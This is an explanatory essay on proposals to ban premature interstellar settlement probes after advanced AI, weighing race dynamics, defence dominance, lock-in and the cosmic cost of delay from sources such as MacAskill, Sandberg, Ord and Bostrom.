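# Banning Premature Races to Settle and Claim Space After Advanced AI

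## What the ban would forbid and why it is proposed

An expansion moratorium would temporarily ban sending settling probes out of the Solar System, or claiming anything beyond it, without broad international agreement. A settling probe is a spacecraft that can build a self-sustaining industry at its destination and launch further probes from there. Nobody can build one today. The proposal comes mainly from researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence. They think advanced AI could make such probes possible in a few decades or less, and they fear that whoever launched first would keep whatever the probes reached.

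The wording of the ban comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), in which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought suggested an international agreement that "nobody should send space-settling probes" out of the Solar System. The ban could be temporary, or it could apply only to launches that lacked widespread approval. The paper also restates the idea as a permit rule, under which extrasolar missions (those leaving the Solar System) would need a high degree of international consensus. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought that August, proposed a clause that negotiators could add to any new space law or treaty. The clause would allow extrasolar travel, or claims to own extrasolar resources, only with international agreement. Alternatively, it would allow such travel only after someone had verified that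 the mission was for science and not for acquiring resources.

A temporary ban would end on some date or event, while a requirement of widespread approval could last forever. The approval requirement also leaves open whose approval counts. Unanimity would give every government a veto, while a simple majority might let a bloc of allies license its own probes. Under the science clause, inspectors would have to check each mission's purpose before launch. MacAskill also lists softer options, such as non-binding accords and norms, and rules that would take effect only once a condition was met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless they are renewed. His precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network under interim agreements. The provisional terms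 helped to bring in countries other than the United States, and definitive agreements took effect about nine years later.

The delay is meant to give humanity time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the ban while asking which problems humanity can safely leave to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some problems will arrive before the AI that could help with them, and a moratorium would keep space settlement from being one of them. The philosopher Toby Ord had already recommended a "long reflection" on the hardest moral questions before humanity spreads to the stars, as the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* recounts. A more recent proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), gives a narrower reason for delay. Every departing probe would carry a superintelligent overseer able to stop the colony from seizing other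 people's resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or endangering the rest of the universe. Launches might have to wait until someone has designed that overseer and set its rules.

### From automated research to self-copying probes

The case for acting now rests on a forecast with several steps, the first of which is about research. From trends up to early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the effort that AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold. Each year, efficiency gains let the same hardware run about ten times as many equally capable models, and the stock of hardware grows about 2.5 times. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort grows at the AI rate instead of the human rate.

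Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort, because the easiest ones are made first and teams working in parallel get in one another's way. In a model that includes both effects, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort over those ten years. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort rises about ten-million-fold. Slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would reduce that margin, and the paper allows another factor of ten for them. It concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

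The second step is an industrial explosion, a period of very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can do nearly all the work. Human labour limits how fast factories can multiply today. If AI guides the work and robots carry it out, factories can build robots, power plants and more factories without human labour. Based on current manufacturing rates, MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even months. Energy supply would not limit this growth soon, since humanity uses the equivalent of only about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

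Growth on that scale would eventually push industry into space. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. (MacAskill and Moorhouse mistakenly print "two-billionths"; Earth's disc covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance.) A Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture a sizeable share of the rest. Getting the first equipment into space is already becoming cheaper. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the cost of launching a kilogram at roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and says SpaceX is aiming for around $10. Once the first equipment is in space, launch costs matter less because industry there can build with material from asteroids and the Moon.

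The last step is a machine that copies itself. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Jay Olson describes an automated craft that finds a world to land on, builds infrastructure there, and eventually makes copies that do the same. The craft does not need to carry living people, and it can be small, cheap and unreliable, as long as a few of the many sent survive the trip and reproduce. Olson cites insects as evidence that flying machines can gather resources and replicate.

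The evidence gets weaker along this chain. The first step extrapolates measured trends, while the only precedent for the last is living things. Estimated dates therefore vary. Olson expects a first launch late this century and gives superintelligence little role. The forum post *The most important thing we'll ever do* treats the development of space within two decades as a real possibility. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that work on a Dyson swarm will begin between 2035 and 2060 and that completing one will take 20 to 60 years, though the author concedes that the second estimate is a subjective opinion. A drafter does not have to choose among these dates, because the case for a rule needs only a fair chance that the capability arrives faster than governments could negotiate once they saw it coming.

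### What lies outside the Solar System

The reachable universe is all the matter that a probe leaving now could ever arrive at. Because space is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, no probe can catch galaxies beyond a certain distance. For craft travelling close to the speed of light, Olson puts the limit at galaxies now about 16 billion light-years away. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies within reach, each with around 100 billion stars, or some 10²¹ stars in total. On those figures, almost everything that anyone could ever own or use lies outside the Solar System.

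No rule exists for sharing out space. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the world will drift into what he calls "seizers keepers", which lawyers know as first possession, the principle that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first. Later generations on Earth have often undone such takings by war, purchase or decolonisation, but the first taking in space might be final if a star system takes far fewer resources to hold than to conquer. Such an irreversible outcome is called lock-in. The people who program the probes could also choose the values and institutions of the settlements, and 80,000 Hours worries that those too might last for an extraordinarily long time.

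Some people who share these worries think the ban focuses on the wrong stage of competition. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the decisive contest comes earlier, over the Sun's energy. An actor with even a partial Dyson swarm could send more probes, sooner, than a rival that headed straight for the nearest star, and could interfere with the laser beams that propel the rival's craft. The paper's rough guess is that events on Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and competition for the Sun's energy about 30 per cent, with almost nothing left for the interstellar stage. One reader replied that growth on Earth alone might give a single actor dominance before anyone went to space.

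The percentages are one person's intuition, but the objection doesn't depend on them. An extrasolar ban would not stop one power from monopolising the Solar System, and a power that had done so could ignore the ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want restrictions on resource grabs within the Solar System. A separate extrasolar rule is worth having if several powers remain when interstellar launches become possible.

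### Travelling, using and claiming

A ban could cover three different acts. Travelling means sending a craft beyond the Solar System. Using means taking material or energy at the destination. Claiming means asserting an exclusive right to a place or its resources. A government could claim Alpha Centauri by declaration, without travelling there or using anything in it. Use has also occurred without a claim to the place. The operators of the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions collected asteroid material and treated the samples as their own, but did not claim the asteroids.

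MacAskill's clause explicitly covers travel and claims. Its science exception indirectly covers use as well, since it would let a craft explore but not take resources. A ban on claims alone would barely restrict a settling probe, which could land, turn the local asteroids into factories and fill the system with its copies while its owners claimed nothing. Any later arrival would find the place occupied. A ban on use alone would cover the conduct that matters, but only once the probe was many light-years from anyone who could object. *A nightwatchman on every probe* likewise argues that every rule for distant settlements has to prevent violations, because news of them could take so long to arrive that punishment would come too late. Departure is the one act within reach of governments on Earth, so a workable ban has to restrict it, even though the harm its proponents fear comes from using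 and keeping what the probes reach.

Such a ban has to hold without exception. Olson imagines a world that bans cosmic expansion for a thousand years, then lapses just long enough for one probe to leave. The effect on the cosmos is the same as if the ban had never existed.

One alternative to the moratorium is prior division, which would allot shares of unreached resources by agreement before anyone sets out. The other is open competition, which would let anyone take whatever they can reach and hold. A version of prior division appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a critical reply, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario ends with permanent property rights over cosmic resources that mirror the distribution of wealth before advanced AI, and with some people buying up other people's galaxies.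 Open competition has few defenders in this literature, but it is what happens without an agreement.

### Whether it is too early to regulate

MacAskill reports that the relevant parties in space law do not seriously discuss rules for large-scale expansion, presumably because they think such expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. According to 80,000 Hours, if they are right, later decisions may undo anything agreed now, and this becomes more likely the further off settlement is. Early rules may also be worse than those a better-informed generation would write.

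Others, who expect AI to change everything soon, doubt that treaties written now would matter, because a misaligned superintelligence would make them irrelevant and an aligned one could presumably write better ones. The essay *On owning galaxies* similarly argues that people believe today's property rights will extend to the stars because they lack imagination.

The main reply is that rules are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument about power in general, using the United States and China as their example. They say each country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share. A moratorium is the same type of bargain, in which each party gives up its chance of going first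 in return for everyone else doing the same.

The strength of this argument depends on what the parties want. A sure fifth of the universe and a one-in-five chance at all of it have the same expected size. A party prefers the sure share only if it values a fifth of the universe at more than a fifth of the value of the whole, or in symbols if u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1), where u(x) is the value it places on a share x and u(0) = 0. This is true of most governments, because their citizens could not use up the resources of even one galaxy. But someone who wants as much of the universe as possible for a single cause, and values the last galaxy as highly as the first, gains nothing from the bargain except the resources that racing would have used up. Olson expects that small, secretive and technically skilled groups with this goal will be the ones to launch. An agreement made behind a veil of ignorance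 can bind states to one another, but it helps against such groups only if the states then police their own territory.

A second reply is that waiting for certainty could mean waiting until the leader is known and a bargain is no longer possible. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between decision-makers realising that widespread settlement is coming and its start. An early moratorium would also do little harm if the forecast proves wrong, since it would forbid something that nobody could do anyway. And the complaint about premature rules applies less to a moratorium than to dividing space in advance, because a moratorium leaves the better-informed generation to decide who gets what.

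A ban may be easier to agree on because interstellar settlement is so remote. Governments give little weight to the far future, so 80,000 Hours suggests that they might readily make concessions about it as a signal of goodwill, though it adds that this may not hold in practice. MacAskill likewise thinks that a new treaty could include an extrasolar clause without much pushback. However, if a government gives up interstellar settlement while it thinks the prospect worthless, that doesn't show whether it will keep to the ban once its own engineers say the first probe is ready.

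## Would the first to launch keep what it reaches?

Someone would gain the most from breaking the moratorium if one burst of launches could reach almost everything and nobody could later take any of it back. Known physics seems to allow such a burst, at least for someone who already commands much of the Sun's energy. It is less certain that nobody could take back what was reached, and the first probe to leave will not always be the first to arrive.

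### Reaching every galaxy from one star

Several later authors start from a calculation in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether humanity could send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within range. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform.

Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme gets its energy from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Mining begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power launches rock and metal into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material is usable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit and then beam their power back to the mine. At these rates, a square kilometre of collector launches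 about 33 kilograms a second, enough over five years for more than 600 further square kilometres. Six rounds of growth at that rate would surround the Sun. In their model, mining uses up the whole planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

The paper assumes that the machine that lands, called the replicator, weighs 30 grams. This figure is based on living things such as the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. The paper's upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of a self-copying machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. Electromagnetic guns or lasers at home would accelerate the probe, so it would carry fuel only for stopping, but that fuel would still make up most of its weight. A fission rocket able to stop 30 grams from 99 per cent of the speed of light would outweigh Jupiter, so the paper pairs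 weaker engines with lower speeds.

| Brakes | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Probes sent | Time to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 230 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
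| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

These times assume that the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half the energy they receive. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to gradually slow them relative to the galaxies around them.

A probe of mass m moving at speed v carries kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 99 per cent of light speed, γ is about 7.1, so a one-kilogram probe carries about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. (The paper's table gives ten times this figure, but its total uses the right one.) Ten billion such probes, one for each galaxy that MacAskill and Moorhouse count as reachable, would carry 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so the whole fleet would need a little under 15 seconds of the Sun's output, or about a minute and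 a half once the losses above are included.

Dust is a more serious obstacle than energy. At these speeds a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits like a grenade, so the launcher has to send spares. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this is 31, which the paper rounds up to 40. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as many grains would raise the number from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that getting beyond the local group of galaxies would be hard at such a density.

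Dust is also much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies. The paper says a direct launch from the Sun may not be feasible, and suggests staging posts a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy (a kiloparsec is about 3,300 light-years). It treats the detour as negligible on a cosmic scale, but in a race between governments it would matter a great deal, because the violator's probes would spend thousands of years reaching the staging posts while its rivals built faster ones. Supplying the energy would also take between 754 and 11,400 years if each replicator weighed 500 tons. The calculation is therefore good evidence that energy would not stop whoever controlled a Dyson swarm, but much weaker evidence that someone without a swarm could take the universe with one secret launch.

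### Why leaving first can mean arriving second

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks who would win if two groups set out from the same place, each trying to claim as much as it could. Each group has a stock of matter that it can turn into probes or into the energy to drive them, so the more probes it makes, the slower they travel. If a fraction f of the stock becomes probes and the rest becomes energy, the probes travel at v = c√(1 − f²). They reach 87 per cent of light speed if half the stock becomes probes, and 99.5 per cent if a tenth does.

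If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group could give up most of its targets and send a few very fast probes to the best ones, but the richer group could do the same and still get there first, though it would miss some other targets for a while. The poorer group has to hope that its rival does not know which targets it has picked.

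An early departure helps less than one might expect. Suppose one ship leaves for a destination at distance L with speed v₁, and another leaves d years later with a higher speed v₂. The later ship arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

The left side grows with distance, so over a long enough journey almost any gain in speed makes up for almost any delay. Sandberg notes that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. The next table applies his formula to two possible improvements, ignoring the expansion of space.

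| Distance | Delay repaid by going from 80% to 99% of light speed | Delay repaid by going from 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 light-years (nearest star) | 1 year | 16 days |
| 200 light-years | 48 years | 2 years |
| 100,000 light-years (width of the Milky Way) | 24,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda galaxy) | 600,000 years | 26,000 years |
| 1 billion light-years | 240 million years | 10 million years |

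A group that launched a year early could therefore win the nearest star, but not a distant galaxy while propulsion was still improving. Sandberg infers that rational competitors would wait until their technology had matured. The richer group would then win, so the poorer one has a motive to launch early and in secret.

Groups can also gain resources during the race. In Sandberg's example, the destination is 200 light-years away. One group starts with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, travels at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would arrive after 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and gathers resources there before heading for the target, it can arrive after 214 years. It must gather for at least seven years to win, and after 40 years it is too late.

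The example favours the second group more than real space would. The model spreads matter evenly, at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year, so the group starts collecting as soon as it leaves home. A real craft at 55 per cent of light speed would need almost eight years to reach the nearest star. It would then have to build an industry there, and Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years for putting captured resources to use. Light takes 200 years to cover the distance and the rival takes 240, so the available margin is only 40 years. Over two million light-years, the same rival would trail light by some 400,000 years, and a few decades spent on industry would matter little. The first group could also gather nearby resources, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

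The race changes again if there is a speed nobody can exceed. Interstellar gas strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons and heats it. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, about 99.7 per cent of light speed, though a long thin probe could go faster. Once both sides are at the limit, a later ship can no longer overtake, and a ship launched a year earlier arrives a year earlier at every destination. Launching then becomes partly a gamble that the rival's craft will break down on the way, and Sandberg thinks groups might knowingly send probes that are likely to fail.

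A later probe with a better design might claim more than an earlier one, even at the same speed. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* objects that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes lie inert for almost the whole trip. It proposes probes that collect matter and copy themselves while still moving, so that a swarm reaches an entire galaxy at once. Suppose such a probe leaves 10,000 years after an inert one, at the same speed. By the time the swarm arrives, the inert probe's offspring can have spread at most 10,000 light-years through a galaxy perhaps 100,000 light-years across, and the swarm takes most of the rest. (The post gives the lead as 20,000 years, which does not fit its own figures, but the conclusion is the same.) The moving probes could also carry a society of researchers, who might find ways to go faster.

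A commenter pointed out that to use matter along the way, a probe must either bring it up to its own speed or stop to collect it, and both take a lot of energy. Swerving towards a star could also lose more time than the extra speed would save. The author replied that a probe making only occasional stops might still average more than 90 per cent of light speed. By Sandberg's figures, stopping helps slower craft. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can get about 4 billion light-years before the expansion of space stops its progress, but one that stops every billion years to re-accelerate gets 86 per cent further. The benefit shrinks as the initial speed approaches that of light. Copying in flight is much more speculative than copying after landing, so the scenario is weak evidence that an early fleet would lose, though it does illustrate how long a lead would have to survive unforeseen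 inventions.

### Whether a latecomer could take it away

Sandberg's model assumes that once a group has claimed resources, nobody can take them from it. He argues that settlers could deter invaders with a scorched-earth threat. Settlers who can turn matter into energy could dissipate everything in their star system before an invader seized it, so the invader would have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing.

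As Sandberg says, threatening to burn the resources deters only an invader who wants them. One that wanted to stop the settlers from using them would accept their destruction. Carrying out the threat also takes equipment that a 30-gram replicator does not have when it lands. With Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year production cycle, a settler with a one-year lead would still be working on its first collectors when the next probe landed. It would hold a small factory on one asteroid, and the rest of the system would be open. A lead matters more if industry can double in weeks. Either way, "claimed" in the model includes a building period when the claim is easy to contest.

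Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours makes the more general argument for defence dominance, a condition in which holding a place takes far fewer resources than conquering it. He draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. They imagine a war between two equally advanced civilisations that have nothing left to invent, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda.

The attacker's most powerful weapon is a beam of light. By combining the output of many stars, it could deliver about a thousand times as much energy each second as it would take to blow the Earth apart, and the target would have no warning. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit despite this delay, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

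Objects fired at near light speed can steer towards a moving target as they approach, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. At 90 per cent of light speed, a shot from Andromeda gives more than 250,000 years of warning if the defender spots the launch. The defender can then make it miss by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the launch did. Invading would be even harder, because the ships have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years before they arrived. They would then face a defender with established industry, while their own supplies were millions of light-years away. Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first probably keeps it.

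This argument is reasonable for old, prepared civilisations in separate galaxies, but the first extrasolar settlements would be young and close together. Between the Sun and the nearest star, an attacker would aim its laser using information 8.5 years out of date, instead of five million. A projectile at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch, and one at 99 per cent about 16 days after. The defender would keep some advantages at that range, such as local industry and no need to brake, but would lose most of the delay and uncertainty that the intergalactic argument relies on.

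Dyson swarms and planets are the easiest targets because they follow predictable orbits. Wiblin's prepared defender takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions of wandering habitats, though he accepts that this uses energy less efficiently. A settler in a hurry to send out more probes would want the more efficient arrangement, even though it is more vulnerable. The attacker might also have better technology than the settler, since it left later. But the settler's sponsors could radio new designs ahead at the speed of light, which no ship could outrun.

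Empty space nearby weakens the defender further. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a forum post on dangers that could spread between stars, suggests that hostile self-copying craft may be easy to stop unless they can first grow in uninhabited space. A settler that held one star and left neighbouring stars empty would give an enemy room to do that, so even a settler that cared only about security would have a reason to keep expanding.

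A settler also could not count on outside help. Wiblin thinks a war on this scale would be so visible that other civilisations might step in. But Forethought expects that even once the news arrived, each neighbour of a conquered galaxy would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishing to others. Forethought's view seems more plausible for distant galaxies, where the helpers would face all the disadvantages of an attacker. If defence does dominate, that also protects settlers whom others would have good reason to stop, such as those who create suffering on a huge scale.

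### Leaving in order to escape

Some groups would launch to escape an authority and would care little how much they took. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what would happen in deep space when police pursue criminals or a powerful group tries to constrain a weaker one. They expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of light speed or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. They think any space-faring group of reasonable size could do either fairly easily, given machines that can turn any new resources into more industry.

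The expansion of space can make an escape permanent. It limits how far a probe can ever travel, and the limit depends on the probe's speed, so a fast group can settle where slower pursuers will never arrive. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, a single launch at 99 per cent of light speed can reach 4.1 billion galaxies and one at 80 per cent only 762 million, so more than four-fifths of the galaxies the faster group can reach are beyond the slower group's range. Between groups with equal speeds, a short head start protects much less, because the pursuer loses only the galaxies near the very edge of the range it would have had by leaving at the same time. *Eternity in six hours* adds that the fugitives benefit if nobody knows which way they went, and that the scenario is more plausible for a civilisation already spread over several stars.

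An attempt to prevent runaways could take far more of the universe than a runaway group, which might end up with only a small part. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a dominant power worried about escape would do best to get everywhere first, with "police probes" across most of the universe, even if it had no wish to use what it found there. The probes could sit unobtrusively for as long as their makers liked. This is awkward for a moratorium, because a government with no designs on other galaxies might still launch if it feared that some group on its own territory was about to leave. Its police probes would have to multiply on arrival, so they would in effect be settling probes.

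Expanding powers would also have reason to hide their advance, because anyone who saw them coming might escape. *Hidden universal expansion* imagines people on Earth noticing an approaching civilisation a century before it arrived. They could rush to build advanced AI and a Dyson swarm, then flee at close to the speed of light, and the pursuers might never catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg think it would be easy to hide from distant observers, since the probes weigh little and shine only briefly as they brake. But rivals inside the Solar System would be much better placed to notice someone diverting the Sun's output into launchers.

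### When the outcome becomes permanent

Lock-in requires a settler to arrive far enough ahead of its rivals to build something it can defend. Greater resources can provide that lead by making its probes faster. Secrecy can too, if the secret lasts longer than the delay a faster rival could make up. That delay may be only a year or so for the nearest star, but it could be millions of years for a distant galaxy. No secret on Earth will last that long, so secrecy would work for a distant galaxy only if probes had already reached their maximum speed.

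The settler must then hold what it reaches. Defence is weakest at the nearest stars, where an early departure matters most, and strongest in distant galaxies, where it matters least. A single early launch is therefore unlikely to decide the fate of the far universe directly, but it could do so indirectly if the launcher held the nearby stars long enough to use them to build faster probes than anyone else could. Controlling the Sun's output would give the same advantage sooner.

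The people who sent the settlers would keep what they reached only if the settlers also stayed loyal. Armstrong and Sandberg are fairly optimistic about this. Their probes go directly to each galaxy and from there to its stars, so as few as two steps may separate the founders from their most distant colony, and values have little chance to drift. Forethought thinks that, over billions of galaxies, cultural drift will inevitably lead some colonies badly astray. If Forethought is right, a government could win the race and still lose what it reached to its probes' descendants, who might have no loyalty to it. Defences strong enough to keep out rivals would also keep out the founders, so both would lose those places for good.

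## What waiting costs and what it buys

A moratorium would hold back everyone, including people whose settlements would do no harm. Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. But these are such a small share of the reachable galaxies that the case for waiting depends mostly on whether the delay makes a good outcome more likely.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

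Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the reachable universe a radius of 16.5 billion light-years for anything travelling at the speed of light. He uses coordinates that stretch along with space, and in those coordinates the radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion,

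which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, out of the roughly 20 billion he counts as reachable. Galaxy counts are uncertain (MacAskill and Moorhouse give 10 billion), but the share does not depend on them. It hardly depends on speed either. Slower probes have a shorter range, but at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed the range shrinks in nearly the same proportion.

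Suppose settlement without a delay has a chance p of going well, and a bad outcome is worth nothing. Waiting that loses a share L of the reachable universe is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome above p / (1 − L). The table assumes that p is 50 per cent.

| Delay | Share lost | Galaxies lost | Chance of a good outcome that repays the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 300 | 50.000001% |
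| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 30,000 | 50.0001% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million | 50.01% |

The loss reaches 1 per cent only after about 50 million years, and 20 per cent after about a billion. Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters, and that it grows too slowly to justify a rush.

The same arithmetic can count against a ban. Suppose that quarrels over a century-long moratorium lowered the chance of a good outcome from 50 per cent to 49.9999 per cent. That loss would be 100 times as large as the loss from the galaxies that slip out of reach in the same century. Anyone drafting a ban can therefore almost ignore the galaxies and focus on how the ban itself changes the chance of a good outcome.

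Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, keeps a constant density. If the density grew, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no fixed limit on how far probes could go. Measurements put the key parameter within about 10 per cent of the constant-density value, but they don't rule out either alternative. Either change would play out over billions of years, so a century's delay would lose little.

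### Bostrom's count of lost lives

In absolute terms, the loss from the same delay looks enormous. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives could exist in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He assumes that it holds about 10¹³ stars, that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star's computer could then run 10²⁵ minds, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. With 10 billion biological people around each star instead, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

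Even so, Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can influence last for years or decades. He estimates that cutting existential risk, the risk that humanity ends or permanently ruins its prospects, by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom measures the loss from delay by how long resources sit idle, and Ord measures it by the resources that go out of reach, but both find that a small gain in safety outweighs a very long wait. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many later writers use Bostrom's title phrase for the loss from failed expansion, although he coined it for the loss from delayed expansion.

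Bostrom assumes that the lives lost to delay would have been worth living. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* asks whether settlement might produce a dystopia instead. If most settlements would be miserable, delay is a gain. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to one such sceptic, warns that people may take these arguments too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space. On Ord's figures, a century's delay loses one part in 50 million, while preventing settlement, as a moratorium that nobody could lift would do, loses everything.

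Bostrom's count also leaves out discounting, which gives benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a century's delay removes 63 per cent of the present value of everything that follows. But at that rate other galaxies are worth practically nothing today, because even light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. Someone who discounts so steeply has little reason to care about distant settlement or a ban on it.

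People alive now have a better reason to hurry. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism on which we owe nothing to people who might never exist. On this view, people living today would have to survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, so the risk that they die of old age has to be weighed against the risk of a catastrophe. He thinks the chance that some people alive today will live that long is at least 1 per cent.

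But a ban on leaving the Solar System would take little from these people. Medicine and economic growth on Earth could continue, and so could industry in the rest of the Solar System. Nothing, not even a radio signal, could come back from the nearest star until at least eight and a half years after a launch. Concern for the living is a much stronger objection to a pause in AI or medical research than to this ban.

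### Rivals from elsewhere

All these calculations leave out alien civilisations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby aliens", civilisations that all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers like us from arising there.

The argument starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If advanced life has to get through n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows as the nth power of the time available. Planets around small, long-lived stars have far more time than Earth, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and habitable planets last less than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain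 why humanity is so early, because a civilisation can arise in empty space only before they have filled the universe.

The model's estimate of the number of steps comes from the history of life on Earth, with 6 as the middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from treating humanity's date as typical. Their expansion must be fast, because slow expanders would show up in the sky as large altered regions, and nobody has seen any. On these estimates, grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The upper figure is only 0.15 per cent of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable.

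Humanity loses more by waiting if it has rivals, because they keep advancing. If humanity's frontier and theirs move at the same speed and would meet t years after a launch today, leaving T years late shifts the border towards Earth by half the distance a frontier covers in T years. With rivals on every side, and ignoring the expansion of space, humanity loses roughly 1.5 × T / t of its volume. For the model's range of meeting times, it loses between one part in 1.3 billion and one part in 130 million for each year of delay, about 4 to 40 times Ord's rate. The loss is still less than one part in a million after a century's delay, and between 0.075 and 0.75 per cent after a million years.

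The estimates rest on a single known civilisation and a sky that looks empty. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is weaker evidence if self-copying machines can expand without leaving signs visible to astronomers. Ord describes one way a civilisation could do this, by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it would arrive too late to warn anyone ahead. Rivals could then be closer than the model implies. But a century's delay would lose as much as 1 per cent only if the frontiers were due to meet within 15,000 years, which would put the rivals inside the Milky Way already.

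### Wasted starlight and disasters at home

A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so waiting a million years to collect its light wastes a ten-thousandth of its output. Ord thinks even this may overstate the loss. Less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of stars will ever become starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation that could use such processes would have little need for the starlight that escaped before it arrived.

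Waiting might even help a civilisation that wanted to do as much computation as possible. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Such a civilisation might do best to settle its galaxies, store their energy and start computing hundreds of billions of years later. Ord notes that other physicists dispute the benefit, and that hardware may not work at such low temperatures.

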